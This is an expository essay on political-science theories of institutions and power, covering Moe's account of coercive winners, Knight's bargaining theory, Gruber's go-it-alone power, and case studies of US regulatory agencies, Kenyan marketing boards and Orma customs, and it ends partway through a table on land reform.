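Moe agrees that theorists don't need new tools. He wants them to use the existing ones differently, by identifying who made an agreement, who else must obey it, and what each of them had before it. This can reverse a conclusion. The hill towns, for example, seem to take part willingly only if a theorist ignores the original status quo.

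Still, the student has a point, because knowing how to measure the victim's loss doesn't tell us when people will turn to robbery or how much they will take. The example starts with a robber who already has the upper hand. Moe's theory of how winners insulate agencies from their opponents does make predictions, but the 2005 article mostly offers a more accurate description of coercion than rival accounts do. It does less to explain how much coercion to expect.

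Moe also concedes that part of the dispute is about definitions. The cooperative account, in which institutions benefit all concerned, is correct if an institution is the agreement among insiders and only insiders count, but it is often wrong if an institution is the agency itself and everyone under its rules counts. Moe thinks neither definition is the true one, so theorists have to choose between them and state their choice clearly.

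This concession weakens his argument less than it might seem. The hill towns together lose 6 million a year under both definitions, and the narrower one just leaves them out of the calculation. A theorist is free to study only the insiders, but can't then conclude that the agency benefits the region's people in general.

### When coercion leaves people better off

The political scientist Margaret Levi had argued since the early 1980s that the powerful shape institutions to protect their own interests. *Why We Need a New Theory of Government*, her 2006 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, takes up Moe's description of institutions as structures of power. She warns that an analysis of bargains includes only people who can bargain. It suits a union negotiating with an employer, but it is "awkward and insensitive" when applied to groups that may be permanent losers,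 such as India's untouchables before independence, or indigenous peoples for most of the history of Canada, Australia and the United States.

Levi's work also qualifies Moe's claim that winners don't need consent. Winning a vote gives a coalition the right to make rules, but it still needs people to follow them, and forcing everyone is expensive. She argues that governments work better with what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance, where people are willing to obey but know the government can punish them if they don't. They are more willing when they get something in return and believe that others have to obey too. If the hill towns switched off their plants at night, the agency would have to pay for more inspectors, and the lake towns might find it cheaper to win the hill towns' cooperation by building them a road.

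The economist Mancur Olson offered a different explanation for why predatory rulers might restrain themselves. He compared a bandit who roams from place to place with one who settles down. Suppose a village can grow 100 sacks of grain a year. If a roving bandit takes all of them, nobody plants the next year. A bandit who means to stay does better by taking 40 every year and keeping other bandits away. The villagers are better off than under the roving bandit, though they would be better off still if they could keep all their grain in peace.

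Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, appeared in 2000, two years after his death. Moe admires it for treating coercion as normal and for telling economists that they can't explain the state by voluntary exchange alone. But he thinks Olson wasted part of the opportunity by arguing mainly with followers of Coase, paying little attention to the cooperative theories of institutions that were the book's real competition, and dismissing earlier work on power by Levi and others.

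Robert Bates (2014) makes the strongest case that coercion can benefit the people subject to it. In *The New Institutionalism*, he argues that power can create wealth, because the threat of punishment lets people make deals they would otherwise be afraid to make. His evidence comes from farming in Africa, where he had found that governments often used their control of agriculture to take money from farmers. He expected Kenya's relative success to be due to free markets. He found instead that most Kenyan farmers had only one licensed buyer for their crops and had to belong to government-sponsored cooperatives.

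Many of these farmers defended the system. The agencies paid prices close to those on world markets and lent farmers money during the growing season. Farmers often had unclear rights to their land, so they couldn't easily offer it as security for a loan. They could use the crop instead, because they had to sell it to the lender. The cooperatives deducted fees that paid for research into better crop varieties. They also fined farmers who planted coffee or tea bushes too close together, because crowded bushes were hard to inspect and let disease spread to other farms. Farmers under these rules were coerced, but they could still be better off than in a free market.

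Uganda's coffee marketing board operated under almost the same law as Kenya's, but in the 1970s it took up to 60 per cent of coffee export revenue, while Kenya's took less than 10 per cent and spent much of that on services for growers. Bates traces the difference to politics. Uganda's rulers came from the poor, dry north and used the board to move money there from the coffee-growing south. Kenya's president, Jomo Kenyatta, came from a coffee region and relied on its votes.

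The comparison supports both Bates's claim that coercion can create wealth and Moe's claim that institutions serve whoever controls them. Kenya's growers did well partly because they were insiders. After Kenyatta died, Daniel arap Moi became president, and his supporters in the west grew much grain and little coffee. The growers kept their coffee board, but Moi did not want it to work for them. Within months he sent auditors and prosecutors into the board and the cooperatives and moved their funds to institutions that served grain farmers.

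## Moe's account of how winners protect their gains

Moe thinks every winning group should expect the kind of reversal that Kenya's coffee growers suffered under Moi. A firm's owners keep it until they choose to sell, but a group that wins public authority "does not own what it creates", as Moe writes in a passage quoted in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001). The group can build the agency it wants, but the next winners take it over and may lawfully change its purpose or close it.

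If the hill towns and their allies win the next election, they could abolish the lake agency. They might gain even more by keeping it and ordering it to bill the lake towns for all ten plants.

Suppose the lake towns foresee this and can choose between two designs. A flexible agency, free to switch to cheaper equipment, is worth 7 million a year to each lake town, but new winners would abolish it. A rigid agency, which must use the methods written into its founding law, is worth 6 million a year, but it would survive. Over two terms, the flexible agency brings a lake town an average of 7 million a year if its side wins the next election and 3.5 million if its side loses. The rigid one brings 6 million either way. With a 10 per cent chance of losing, the flexible agency is the better choice, at 6.65 million a year on average. With an even chance, its average falls to 5.25 million. The rigid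 agency becomes the better choice once the chance of losing passes two in seven.

Moe argues that political uncertainty leads the winning group to choose "structural designs it would never favor on technical grounds alone". The group would then knowingly accept a worse agency to protect its gains.

By winners Moe mainly means interest groups. In his 1989 chapter he argues that it makes little sense to start with politicians, because legislators mostly supply the structures that organised groups request. Legislators could try to keep control of an agency for themselves, but according to Wikisum, Moe thinks they seldom try hard, for several reasons. The winning group presses them to give up control, and serious oversight takes time that they can put to better use elsewhere. Both sides will also lobby a legislator known to control an agency in every later dispute. Legislators do still want to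 be able to intervene in particular matters, such as a constituent's complaint.

### How to insulate an agency

The most direct method is to write a detailed law. If the lake law specifies which plants the towns must build and by what date, a later director who dislikes the policy cannot relax it. That would take a new law, which the agency's opponents may not have the votes to pass. But a director who supports the policy is also bound to the same plants, even if a better option becomes available.

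Winners also want professional staff. They would want them even without political uncertainty, because engineers who follow the standards of their profession behave predictably even when nobody is watching, and because no group can work out in advance how an agency should handle every case. Moe argues that political uncertainty makes groups rely on professionals more than they otherwise would. Professionals defend their independence, so they will resist a hostile legislature, though they may resist a friendly one too. Winners also want few political appointees, because the next president could use those posts to influence the agency.

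In Moe's account, winning coalitions limit oversight of an agency because their opponents may be the ones holding the hearings in five years. If they worried only about disobedient officials, they would want plenty of hearings and reports. Keeping politicians out makes it harder for the winners themselves to notice when the agency drifts, but they accept that risk because they fear their opponents more.

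Winners can also protect an agency by choosing where in the government to put it. It may be safest inside a department whose leaders and clients sympathise with it, or outside all the departments if none is sympathetic.

Finally, winners can route decisions through the courts. If any resident can sue the lake agency for failing to enforce the law, residents can defend the original bargain after the politicians who made it leave office. The agency must then spend money on lawyers and paperwork, and its engineers will spend time preparing evidence for judges instead of inspecting plants. McCubbins and colleagues treat such procedures as a way to control officials. De Figueiredo notes that, in Moe's account, rigid procedures also hold an agency to its original purpose when later politicians want something else.

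### What opponents and presidents add

Winners would have reason to do all this even if they could write the law alone, but in the United States they rarely can. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president's office, and each of these is a veto point, where someone can block it. Opponents who can't stop an agency can still demand changes to its design in exchange for letting the bill through. Winners therefore often need some consent from the losers, which qualifies Moe's claim that they don't need it.

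The opponents want an agency that does very little. They ask for hearings, rights of appeal, studies of the costs of each decision, and easy access for politicians. Some of these requests are reasonable, but they can also delay the agency. Suppose the hill towns' allies insist that the agency study the costs to each town before ordering a plant, and that the town may then appeal. If the study takes one year and the appeal two, a hill town saves 9 million before it has to build anything.

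Winners and opponents want opposite things on oversight and political appointments, but both may ask for elaborate procedures and a role for the courts. This is a problem for the theory because a cumbersome procedure in a law can be explained by either the winners' fear or the losers' sabotage, and neither explanation can be proved wrong without evidence of who proposed it.

Voters hold presidents responsible for the government as a whole, and presidents care about how history will judge them, so Moe expects them to be less responsive to special interests than legislators are. They want a bureaucracy they can direct from the centre, which would look much more like a textbook organisation than the one they get. But groups and legislators have usually designed the agency already, so presidents add their own controls, such as loyal appointees and White House review of the agency's decisions.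 According to Wikisum, Moe had described this habit in a 1985 essay, which traced it from Franklin Roosevelt to Ronald Reagan.

The agency's managers then have to satisfy a detailed statute, the courts and the White House, whose requirements may conflict. Moe concludes that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" because nobody with a say in the design puts performance first. The winners care more about the agency's survival, and their opponents would prefer that it fail. Even the president, who does want effective government, wants it to serve presidential priorities, which may differ from the agency's.

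Moe judges an agency's effectiveness by how well it performs its official task, which is a rather narrow standard. A cost study that delays a foolish rule makes the agency worse at that task, but may leave the public better off.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Moe tested his argument on three agencies that the United States created between 1970 and 1972. Cases from one country and such a short period can't show what winners do when they feel secure, a question de Figueiredo tries to answer.

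The Consumer Product Safety Commission grew out of an official inquiry. In June 1970 the Senate Commerce Committee heard that each year accidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. The inquiry recommended a new independent commission. According to Michael Lemov's *Oral History Interview*, Lemov, the inquiry's general counsel, then looked for a job in Congress to turn its draft bill into law. The Nixon administration wanted to give the work to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, a cabinet member, and to require long and complicated procedures for every new rule.

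Consumer advocates won on the main point. The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) gave the commission five members with staggered seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president might wait up to five years, longer than a presidential term, for a majority of the seats to fall vacant. The chair, once chosen, kept the post until that member's term ended.

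The Act also made it hard for a future commission to do nothing. Any consumer could petition for a safety rule, and the commission had 120 days to answer. If it refused, the consumer could sue, and a judge who found the product unreasonably dangerous would order the commission to start work on a rule. This right to sue covered only petitions filed more than three years after the Act, which gave manufacturers some respite. Once the commission announced it was considering a standard, it had 210 days to propose a rule or drop the matter, and then 60 more to issue the rule or withdraw it. It could extend both deadlines.

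Other clauses helped the companies that the commission was supposed to regulate. Before drafting a safety standard, the commission had to invite outsiders to write one and accept at least one competent offer. The outsider normally had up to 150 days, during which the commission generally could not prepare its own draft. Each rule needed findings about its effect on the product's cost, usefulness and availability, and a court could uphold the rule only if substantial evidence supported those findings. The commission also had to give a manufacturer notice, usually 30 days, before publishing information that identified its product. It had no authority over tobacco or firearms.

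Wikisum quotes Moe as concluding that structure here was "a means of political attack and defense". The Act fits that description well, but its text doesn't show who asked for which clause, and some of these provisions may have been included for other reasons.

### The Occupational Safety and Health Administration

The historical record is clearer for OSHA, the agency that protects American workers. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* recounts how the two sides fought over the agency's structure. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the Secretary of Labor set and enforce safety standards for 50 million workers. Unions supported the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, led the opposition. The bill never came to a vote.

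In 1969 Nixon proposed a different design, in which a five-member board would set and enforce the standards and the Labor Department would only inspect workplaces. The Chamber now supported the plan, mainly because of the board, while the unions rejected it completely. By then business had accepted that some safety law was inevitable, so the fight was largely about who would run the programme.

In the Senate, an attempt to substitute Nixon's plan failed by two votes. Senator Jacob Javits, a Republican, then proposed a compromise in which the Secretary of Labor would set standards and a separate commission would hear appeals against the department's enforcement. Senate Democrats and the administration agreed. The final law followed the Senate bill closely, although the Senate gave up a clause that would have let the Secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger.

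According to OSHA, this law created three permanent agencies. OSHA itself is part of the Labor Department, a second agency does research, and a commission hears appeals. Moe blames business for this "ingeniously fragmented" arrangement. He also blames the unions for burdening the agency with clumsy provisions to force it to act, because they feared a less friendly government later. One such provision requires the Labor Department to inspect a workplace whenever workers give it reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger, even if its inspectors have more urgent places to go.

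Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, supports part of this account. Business representatives had already asked for the main changes that appeared in Nixon's bill, as Moe would expect of opponents who can't prevent a law. But Donnelly doubts that union leaders were mainly responsible for the law. In 1964 the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, gave job safety 11 sentences in a 24-page platform, and safety disputes never caused more than 1.6 per cent of strikes during the 1960s. Donnelly instead credits ordinary workers, such as the 9,000 who walked out of three Ford plants in Cleveland in 1966, and politicians in both parties who needed their votes. If Donnelly is right, Moe's approach of starting with organised groups explains OSHA's design better than why Congress took up job safety.

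It is also odd that the unions wanted the job safety agency in the Labor Department. The president appoints the Secretary of Labor, and in 1970 the president was Nixon, so the department was not an obvious protection from hostile politicians. Business wanted an independent board for job safety, much as consumer advocates wanted an independent commission for product safety. Moe can answer that unions had longstanding allies in the Labor Department, whereas consumers had no department of their own. That is plausible, but it means that an agency's independence alone does not show that it is insulated from politicians.

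### The Environmental Protection Agency

In 1970 President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency through a reorganisation plan, which Congress could reject but not amend. The plan gathered pollution programmes from several departments into one agency with a single head, who reported to the president and had no fixed term. This was close to the centralised design that Moe expects presidents to want.

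Environmental groups and their allies in Congress put their protections into the laws the agency had to carry out. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. It also set deadlines for the agency and let citizens sue if the agency failed to perform its duties. Car manufacturers protested that they couldn't meet the date and got the right to apply for a one-year delay. In 1971 the White House budget office began sending the agency's major rules to other departments for comment before the agency could issue them.

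The agency had a head who served at the president's pleasure and a workload set by Congress, and anyone unhappy with the result could go to court. Moe calls it "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy". The deadlines may also have been meant simply to speed up the work, since earlier clean-air laws had left most of it to the states and progress had been slow.

### Presidential and parliamentary systems

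Writing safeguards into a law is useful only if the law is hard to change. Moe and Caldwell (1994) use this point in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* to explain why presidential and parliamentary governments should build different agencies.

Suppose repealing the lake law in a presidential system requires two chambers and a president to agree, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of favouring repeal. Repeal then succeeds one time in eight, compared with one time in two in a parliamentary system where one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Real chances aren't independent, because one party can win all three in a landslide, but extra veto points still make repeal harder. Moe adds that an agency's defenders don't need to keep the original coalition together, because a weaker coalition or a few temporary allies can block a hostile bill.

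An American group that briefly has the votes should therefore write as much as it can into law. Its British counterpart would gain little by doing so, because the next government could repeal the safeguards along with the agency. A British majority also wouldn't have to let its opponents weaken the design, since they have no veto to bargain with. Agencies in parliamentary systems should thus escape both kinds of damage and be simpler and easier to direct. The losing side in these systems has less power to soften a law when it passes, but can undo the law sooner if it wins.

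New Zealand doesn't fit this contrast neatly. Until the 1990s one party usually controlled its single-chamber parliament, so legal safeguards should have offered little protection. Yet Johnson found that Horn's theory, which also relies on such safeguards, fits the country. Perhaps governments avoid open repeal because it is embarrassing, even when no one can block it. Or the theory may fit because it also considers how hard it is to keep officials faithful.

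### Other explanations of the same features

People who worked on these agencies often explain their structure without mentioning fear of the next election. Pittle (2025) told the Senate that much of the product safety commission's success came from its insulation from political and commercial interference, which mattered because its work is technical. On this view, independence makes an agency more effective, whereas Moe argues that winners accept a less effective agency in order to insulate it. Pittle was defending the commission's independence, which it has since lost, as Trumka (2026) laments in *Stripping Agency Independence Has Condemned Americans to Death*.

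Sasso uses a formal model to suggest how both could be right. In the model, winners protect their gains by making the agency work well. A legislator who may lose power leaves a decision to an expert, who can also improve the quality of the policy. The expert picks a policy that the legislator's successor will want to keep. In the lake example, engineers might design plants that turn sewage into cheap fertiliser for hill farmers, and a legislature run by the hill towns might then leave the agency alone.

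Fairness is another possible motive. Lawmakers wanted the product safety commission to be "unfettered by political dictates, self-interested industry pressure or blind consumer zeal", in words quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026), so they wanted it to be independent of the winners too. Fairness could also explain OSHA's separate appeals commission, because few employers would want the department that accuses them to decide whether they are guilty.

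The theory of McCubbins and colleagues explains detailed laws and deadlines about as well as Moe's does. It is worse at explaining commissioners whom hardly anyone can dismiss, because a coalition that feared only disobedient officials would want to be able to dismiss them.

Independence might also protect members of the winning coalition from one another. In the late nineteenth century, according to *From classical to progressive liberalism*, liberals and populists both wanted to change policies that favoured business, but reform threatened to shift too much power to one partner. An agency with some independent power and preferences close to the liberals' made it easier for the two groups to join forces. On this account, winners would want such an agency even if their common opponents had no hope of returning to office.

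Comparisons could help separate these explanations. If expertise explains independence, agencies with equally technical work should be similarly independent, however secure their founders feel. Moe's theory predicts more insulation where founders expect to lose power. If lawmakers care about fairness, they should give regulated companies a hearing even when those companies have no votes or vetoes to bargain with.

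The U.S. Congress generally barred the commission from drafting its own product safety standard while outsiders were drafting one. A concession to opponents explains this restriction better than a search for expertise does. Industry engineers knew more about lawnmowers than a new commission did, which could explain why Congress wanted outsiders to write standards, but the commission could have invited outside drafts while working on its own. Congress made an exception where the only accepted offer to write a standard came from a company that made or sold the product. Legislators evidently saw the danger of letting companies write their own rules, yet they still restricted the commission in most other cases.

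## Knight's account of bargaining, and where Moe disagrees

Moe's winners need a legislature, but people also live by many rules that no legislature passed, such as who gives way on a narrow road or whose cattle drink first at a well. Knight begins with rules like these. In his 1992 book, which Moe quotes, Knight calls institutions "a by-product of conflicts over distributional gains". He means that rules result from people's struggles to get the larger share for themselves, and that nobody needs to have intended to give the community a good rule.

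Knight starts from the fact that rules affect who gets what. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, he infers that self-interested people will seek whichever rules give them the greatest share, so a conflict over benefits becomes a conflict over rules too. He thinks his rivals should accept this, since they also assume self-interest.

### How a bargain becomes a rule

In a hypothetical case, two herders depend on a well that silts up unless both help clear it. They could agree that the richer herder's cattle always drink first, or that the poorer herder's do. If they can't agree, nobody clears the well. The richer herder can fall back on a small spring, but the poorer herder has no other water.

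| Outcome | Richer herder | Poorer herder |
|---|---|---|
| Richer herder's cattle drink first | 6 | 3 |
| Poorer herder's cattle drink first | 3 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 0 |

Both herders do better with either agreement than with none, but each prefers a different one. A party's breakdown payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails, here 2 for the richer herder and 0 for the poorer. The spring makes it easier for the richer herder to hold out.

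Each herder can give in and take 3, or hold out for 6 and risk getting no agreement. Holding out is the better choice for the richer herder if the chance of failure is below 75 per cent, and for the poorer herder if it is below 50 per cent. If both put the chance of failure at 60 per cent, the richer herder holds out, expecting 3.6 on average, while the poorer herder gives in because holding out would bring only 2.4 on average.

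This is only a tendency. A richer herder who was sure the poorer one would never give in would accept 3, because 3 is still better than 2. If the spring were worth 4, though, the richer herder would refuse anything less than 6, and the poorer herder would have to give in or go without.

If the same bargain is repeated at dozens of wells, poorer herders see their neighbours giving in and come to expect richer herders to hold out, while richer herders come to expect poorer ones to yield. A poorer herder who then insists on going first ends up with 0, and a richer herder who offers to go second gives up 3 for nothing. The richer herder's cattle come to drink first at every well, although nobody proposed or enacted such a rule. Knight's essay *Models, Interpretations, and Theories* likewise traces rules that emerge without central direction to repeated dealings, and uses inequalities of power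 to explain which rules emerge.

### Marriage and pasture among the Orma

Knight tested the theory with the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had done fieldwork among the Orma, a people of northeastern Kenya. In *Changing Social Norms* (1997), they look at three changing customs. The Orma had held land in common for centuries, but were now petitioning the government for cooperative ranches. Bridewealth, the property that a groom's family gives to the bride's family, seemed to be giving way to indirect dowry, in which the property goes to the bride herself. People who until recently had always married outside their clan were now marrying within it, sometimes within the extended family.

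Ensminger and Knight define social norms as informal rules that let people benefit from acting together. They distinguish a norm from a habit by how others react when someone departs from it. Neighbours may be surprised if a herder who always comes to the well at dawn turns up at noon, but they will feel entitled to do something about it if the herder jumps the queue. A law differs from both because the state enforces it.

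They then compare coordination, competition and bargaining as explanations of how norms arise. Coordination, as with the side of the road people drive on, works best when everyone gains equally from the rule. In competition, people who choose efficient arrangements crowd out those who don't, which requires real competitive pressure, such as many people seeking the same resources. Each explanation may account for some norms under some conditions, so Ensminger and Knight don't treat them as rival theories. They conclude that bargaining was the main mechanism among the Orma, and that unequal bargaining power was the most important source of change.

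Coordination is a poor explanation of bridewealth because the two families want different rules. The groom's parents give up property under both bridewealth and indirect dowry, but an indirect dowry stays with their son's new household, while bridewealth goes to the bride's parents. On Knight's theory, the outcome should depend on which family would lose less if the marriage fell through.

A change of custom can also leave some people worse off. Parents who gave cattle when their sons married, and expected to receive cattle for their daughters, lose if bridewealth disappears before their daughters marry.

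### Adding law and the state

Informal rules have no police to enforce them. Knight points out in the chapter *Stability and Change* (1992) that they work only as long as people find it in their interest to comply. A poorer herder who finds a new spring has less reason to let the neighbour's cattle drink first. If enough people break a rule or try to change it, the rule may collapse.

According to Knight, people create formal rules to stabilise a custom or to change it. They may also need rules for dealings that no custom covers, and the most important of these are rules for making collective decisions. Formal rules add an outside enforcer who can punish disobedience, which is how law and the state enter Knight's account.

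The Orma petitions were a step in this direction, because people who had managed their land by custom were asking a government to change the arrangement. At the well, the richer herders might ask a district council to fine anyone who waters cattle out of turn. The fines would discourage resistance, so the richer herders would no longer need to hold out at every well.

### The same bargain from another starting point

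In the bargain at the well, the herders started with no agreement. Suppose instead that they have long taken turns drinking first, and that each gets 4 from this. As long as they can keep taking turns, neither the poorer herder nor the richer one will accept an offer of 3. Neither can get more than 4 without the other's consent, so the arrangement stays in place.

The richer herder then makes taking turns impossible, perhaps by getting the council to ban it. Only the three options in the table above remain. The poorer herder still prefers 3 to 0, and so accepts.

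| Starting point | At the start (richer / poorer) | At the end (richer / poorer) | Change (richer / poorer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 / 0 | 6 / 3 | +4 / +3 |
| Taking turns | 4 / 4 | 6 / 3 | +2 / −1 |

Knight's basic model describes herders who start with no agreement and divide a gain unequally. Moe is concerned with herders who were taking turns until one of them removed that option. An observer who saw only the final bargain could not tell which had happened, because the poorer herder chooses 3 over 0 either way, much as the robbery victim chooses to hand over the money.

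The herders' combined payoff rises in both cases, from 2 to 9 or from 8 to 9, which makes the theories harder to test than they seem. Leeson and Harris (2018), in *Testing rational choice theories of institutional change*, compare a "cooperation theory", which predicts that new institutions increase total wealth, with a "conflict theory", associated with Knight, which predicts that the powerful gain most. Both predictions can be true of the same institution, as they are at the well, so evidence for one theory is not evidence against the other.

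Leeson and Harris make this point against Coleman and Mwangi's study of the Maasai, who herd cattle in Kajiado in southern Kenya. Land reforms turned the Maasai's common land into group ranches in the 1960s, and many of the ranches split into individual plots in the 1990s. Most plots were too small to support a herd in such a dry place, so some households recombined theirs. Using a 2008 survey of 539 households on eight ranches, Coleman and Mwangi found that shared land was more heavily grazed and in worse condition than private land. A few households held much of it, and those with more land had larger herds. Coleman and Mwangi concluded that power explained the return to common land better than efficiency did.

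Leeson and Harris reply that although sharing land leads to overgrazing, it also saves the cost of enforcing boundaries and reduces the risk from drought, so the households may have gained overall. An unequal result doesn't count against efficiency either, because efficiency concerns only the total gain.

They are right if the theory is only that institutions increase the total. But in the cooperative account that Moe attacks, institutions benefit everyone concerned, and the poorer herder's loss of 1 contradicts that whatever happens to the total. To test that account among the Maasai, researchers would need to know how each household fared before and after the land was recombined, which a comparison of shared and private land at one time can't show.

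### Moe's two criticisms

Moe credits Knight with the first systematic challenge to the basic reasoning of rational-choice theory and calls the attempt "admirably ambitious". But he doubts that others can build on it, for two reasons. First, Knight deals mainly with informal social institutions and says little about the formal ones that make up the state. Second, and more important to Moe, Knight almost always analyses how people divide gains "with no one losing". Theorists ordinarily use bargaining models for voluntary agreements, so Moe questions whether these models suit cases where some people impose losses on others.

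Moe makes a similar complaint about the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who set out to show that power matters in international telecommunications. In Krasner's analysis, the stronger countries have more say over which agreement everyone adopts, but every country that cooperates still ends up better off.

The complaint about informal institutions is a fair description of the book. Only one of its seven chapters is mainly about formal institutions, and Moe's agencies, with their commissioners and statutory deadlines, are very different from customs at a well. But Knight does have an account of the state, and he puts custom first because formal rules depend on informal ones to work. A law that fines the hill towns will achieve little if the agency's inspectors all expect one another to take bribes. The chapter also gives special importance to rules for collective decisions, such as the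 majority rule that let the lake towns win.

Knight's wording lends some support to the complaint about gains, since he writes of "distributional gains" and of people seeking the greatest share of the benefits. Still, the claim that institutions arise from conflict doesn't require everyone to benefit. Leeson and Harris recognise a stronger version of conflict theory in which the powerful gain at the expense of the weak.

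Knight's theory also covers changes in existing rules, which can easily create losers. Suppose custom had let the poorer herder's cattle drink first because the poorer herder had the spring, with a payoff of 6 for the poorer herder and 3 for the richer one. The spring dries up and another appears on the richer herder's land. The richer herder can now hold out, and the custom may eventually reverse. If it does, the poorer herder falls from 6 to 3 without any law or violence. Parents who lose their expected bridewealth are in much the same position. Moe wrote "almost always", which leaves room for such cases, but they aren't marginal to a theory of institutional change.

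The best reply to Moe is that a powerful party can change what others get if they refuse a deal (their breakdown payoff). The fine in the lake law, for example, lowers a hill town's breakdown payoff from 0 to −4 million a year, so the town builds a plant and accepts −3 million. A bargaining theorist can model this in two stages. The parties first compete to worsen one another's breakdown payoffs, then bargain over what remains.

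Moe comes close to accepting this. In a note, he mentions the political scientist Gary Miller's suggestion that power might consist of influence over another party's "reversion levels", another name for breakdown payoffs. Moe thinks this may be a type of agenda control. If so, he and Knight can describe the same act in different terms, and there is less reason to doubt that a bargaining model can represent coercion.

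In Knight's simple bargain, the breakdown payoff shows who can hold out and is also the baseline for measuring gains. Once the lake towns have changed that payoff, it is no longer a good baseline. To show who has lost, a theorist using Knight's model therefore also needs to compare the outcome with the original status quo, as Moe does.

### Joining an institution one never wanted

There is no world legislature that could outvote a country the way the lake towns outvoted the hill towns, which seems to favour the cooperative account. The political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that powerful countries create international institutions for their own ends, but argued that other countries join only because they benefit. Moe quotes a later group of researchers who assumed that states must gain from institutions over the long run "or else they will abandon them".

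Lloyd Gruber disputes this inference. He argues that some countries matter so much in a particular field that they can create an institution without the others and, by doing so, change everyone's situation. He calls this "go-it-alone power". In the illustration below, two leading countries can form a trade bloc with or without a third.

| Outcome | Each leading country | Third country |
|---|---|---|
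| No bloc | 10 | 10 |
| The two leaders form a bloc | 12 | 6 |
| All three join | 13 | 8 |

The third country would prefer that there were no bloc. But the leaders each gain 2 by forming one without the third country, so they do. The third country then gets 6 if it stays out and 8 if it joins, so it joins willingly, even though this leaves it 2 worse off than before the bloc.

The leaders must gain from going ahead on their own. If a bloc of two gave them only 9 each, the third country could safely refuse to join, knowing that they would rather drop the plan. The same condition helps explain why losers don't leave. According to the publisher's description of Gruber's book *Ruling the World*, many of the beneficiaries would still benefit if the losers opted out. A country that left this bloc would fall from 8 to 6, because leaving would not restore the original situation, in which it had 10.

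Unlike the robber, the leaders need not threaten the third country or wish it any harm. Moe expects people to disagree about whether to call such cases coercion, depending on how large the loss is and whether anyone intended it.

Gruber's European case is the European Monetary System, set up in 1979 to limit movements between national currencies. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), he argues that France and Germany were its real beneficiaries and could create it by themselves. Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred the earlier system of floating exchange rates. Once France and Germany were ready to proceed, that system was no longer available, and Italy and the United Kingdom joined "simply to avoid being left behind".

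The other case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. The United States and Canada already had a free-trade agreement, and Gruber treats them as the prime movers. He thinks Mexico would have preferred no free-trade agreement in North America. But Canadian firms now had better access to the American market, so Mexico could either join them or compete at a disadvantage.

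Gruber brings Knight's and Moe's kinds of power together in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2005). He expects the participants with the most influence over an institution to be those who are fairly content without one, like the herder with a spring, and those who can make it impossible for anyone to go on without one, as he thinks France and Germany did.

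Gruber (1999), in *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance*, also explains why such agreements create supranational bodies, for example to settle disputes. The usual view is that these bodies make cooperation more efficient. Using NAFTA as his case, Gruber argues that they can also make an agreement less harmful to the domestic opponents of the government that signs it, so that those opponents have less reason to undermine it if they later take office.

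### How good is the evidence?

Moe admires Gruber's argument but is cautious about the cases, because it is hard to calculate what each country expected to gain under alternatives that never happened. The argument depends on how Mexico's leaders would have ranked a North America with no free-trade agreements, an option they no longer had when they decided. Their public statements are weak evidence, because a government that has just signed a treaty will want voters to believe it is a good one, and may exaggerate how little choice it had if the treaty is unpopular.

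Mexico also asked for the negotiations. Its leaders wanted a treaty partly because it would make their market reforms harder to reverse, and they might have wanted one even if Canada had never made a deal with the United States. Gruber can answer that a country that fears exclusion has good reason to ask to join. The request is consistent with both explanations.

Cameron describes the countries' motives differently in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*. In this account, Mexico sought economic benefits from NAFTA, while the United States cared more about geopolitics. Canada was the reluctant party because its politicians expected little economic benefit and no additional political influence from a three-way agreement. If Cameron is right, Canada may be a better example of Gruber's mechanism than Mexico. Once the Americans and Mexicans had decided to negotiate,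 Canada could join or stay out, but it could no longer count on being the only neighbour with free access to the American market.

The European case has a different problem, which is that Italy and Britain responded differently to the same fait accompli from France and Germany. In 1979 Italy joined the system's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which stabilised currencies, while Britain stayed out. Aspinwall compares the French, Italian and British decisions and argues that neither economic circumstances nor interests can explain the difference, pointing instead to domestic politics. Governments joined where centrists held power, and constitutional arrangements for sharing power affected whether they did.

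Britain did join the mechanism in 1990, which fits Gruber's claim that reluctant countries may come in eventually. It left in 1992, so staying outside was evidently bearable. Go-it-alone power may have put pressure on Italy and Britain, but it doesn't explain why Italy gave in eleven years before Britain.

Better evidence would come from what reluctant governments did before the institution existed. Governments that expected its mere existence to hurt them should have tried to stop the leaders from creating it, while those that only wanted better terms should have bargained over its details, as Knight would expect of parties dividing a gain. Even if Gruber is wrong about both of his cases, his reasoning shows that a country's decision to join an institution doesn't prove that the country benefits from the institution's existence.

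### How unequal power can keep a bad institution alive

Knight's herders at least reach an agreement that is better than none. But bargaining can also fail when one side has too much to lose. Busch and Muthoo (2025) use a formal model in *Power and Inefficient Institutions* to explain why people may keep an institution even when another would produce more in total.

Busch and Muthoo's main example is land ownership in poor countries such as India. In many villages a few landlords own most of the land, employ the landless villagers and lend them money. Large farms tend to be less productive than small ones, so dividing up the land should increase output. Busch and Muthoo argue that landlords may refuse to give up land even if the villagers could compensate them out of the increase, because owning it also gives them an advantage in bargaining over wages and credit.

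In a numerical version with one landlord, the landlord now gets 8 from the land and 8 from the wage and credit arrangements, while the villagers get 1 from each. Reform would raise the income from land to 10. Without a large estate, the landlord would have no special advantage in bargaining over wages and credit, and the two sides would split 10 equally.

| | Landlord | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
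| Before reform | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 18 |
| After reform, on the landlord's best terms | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 20 |

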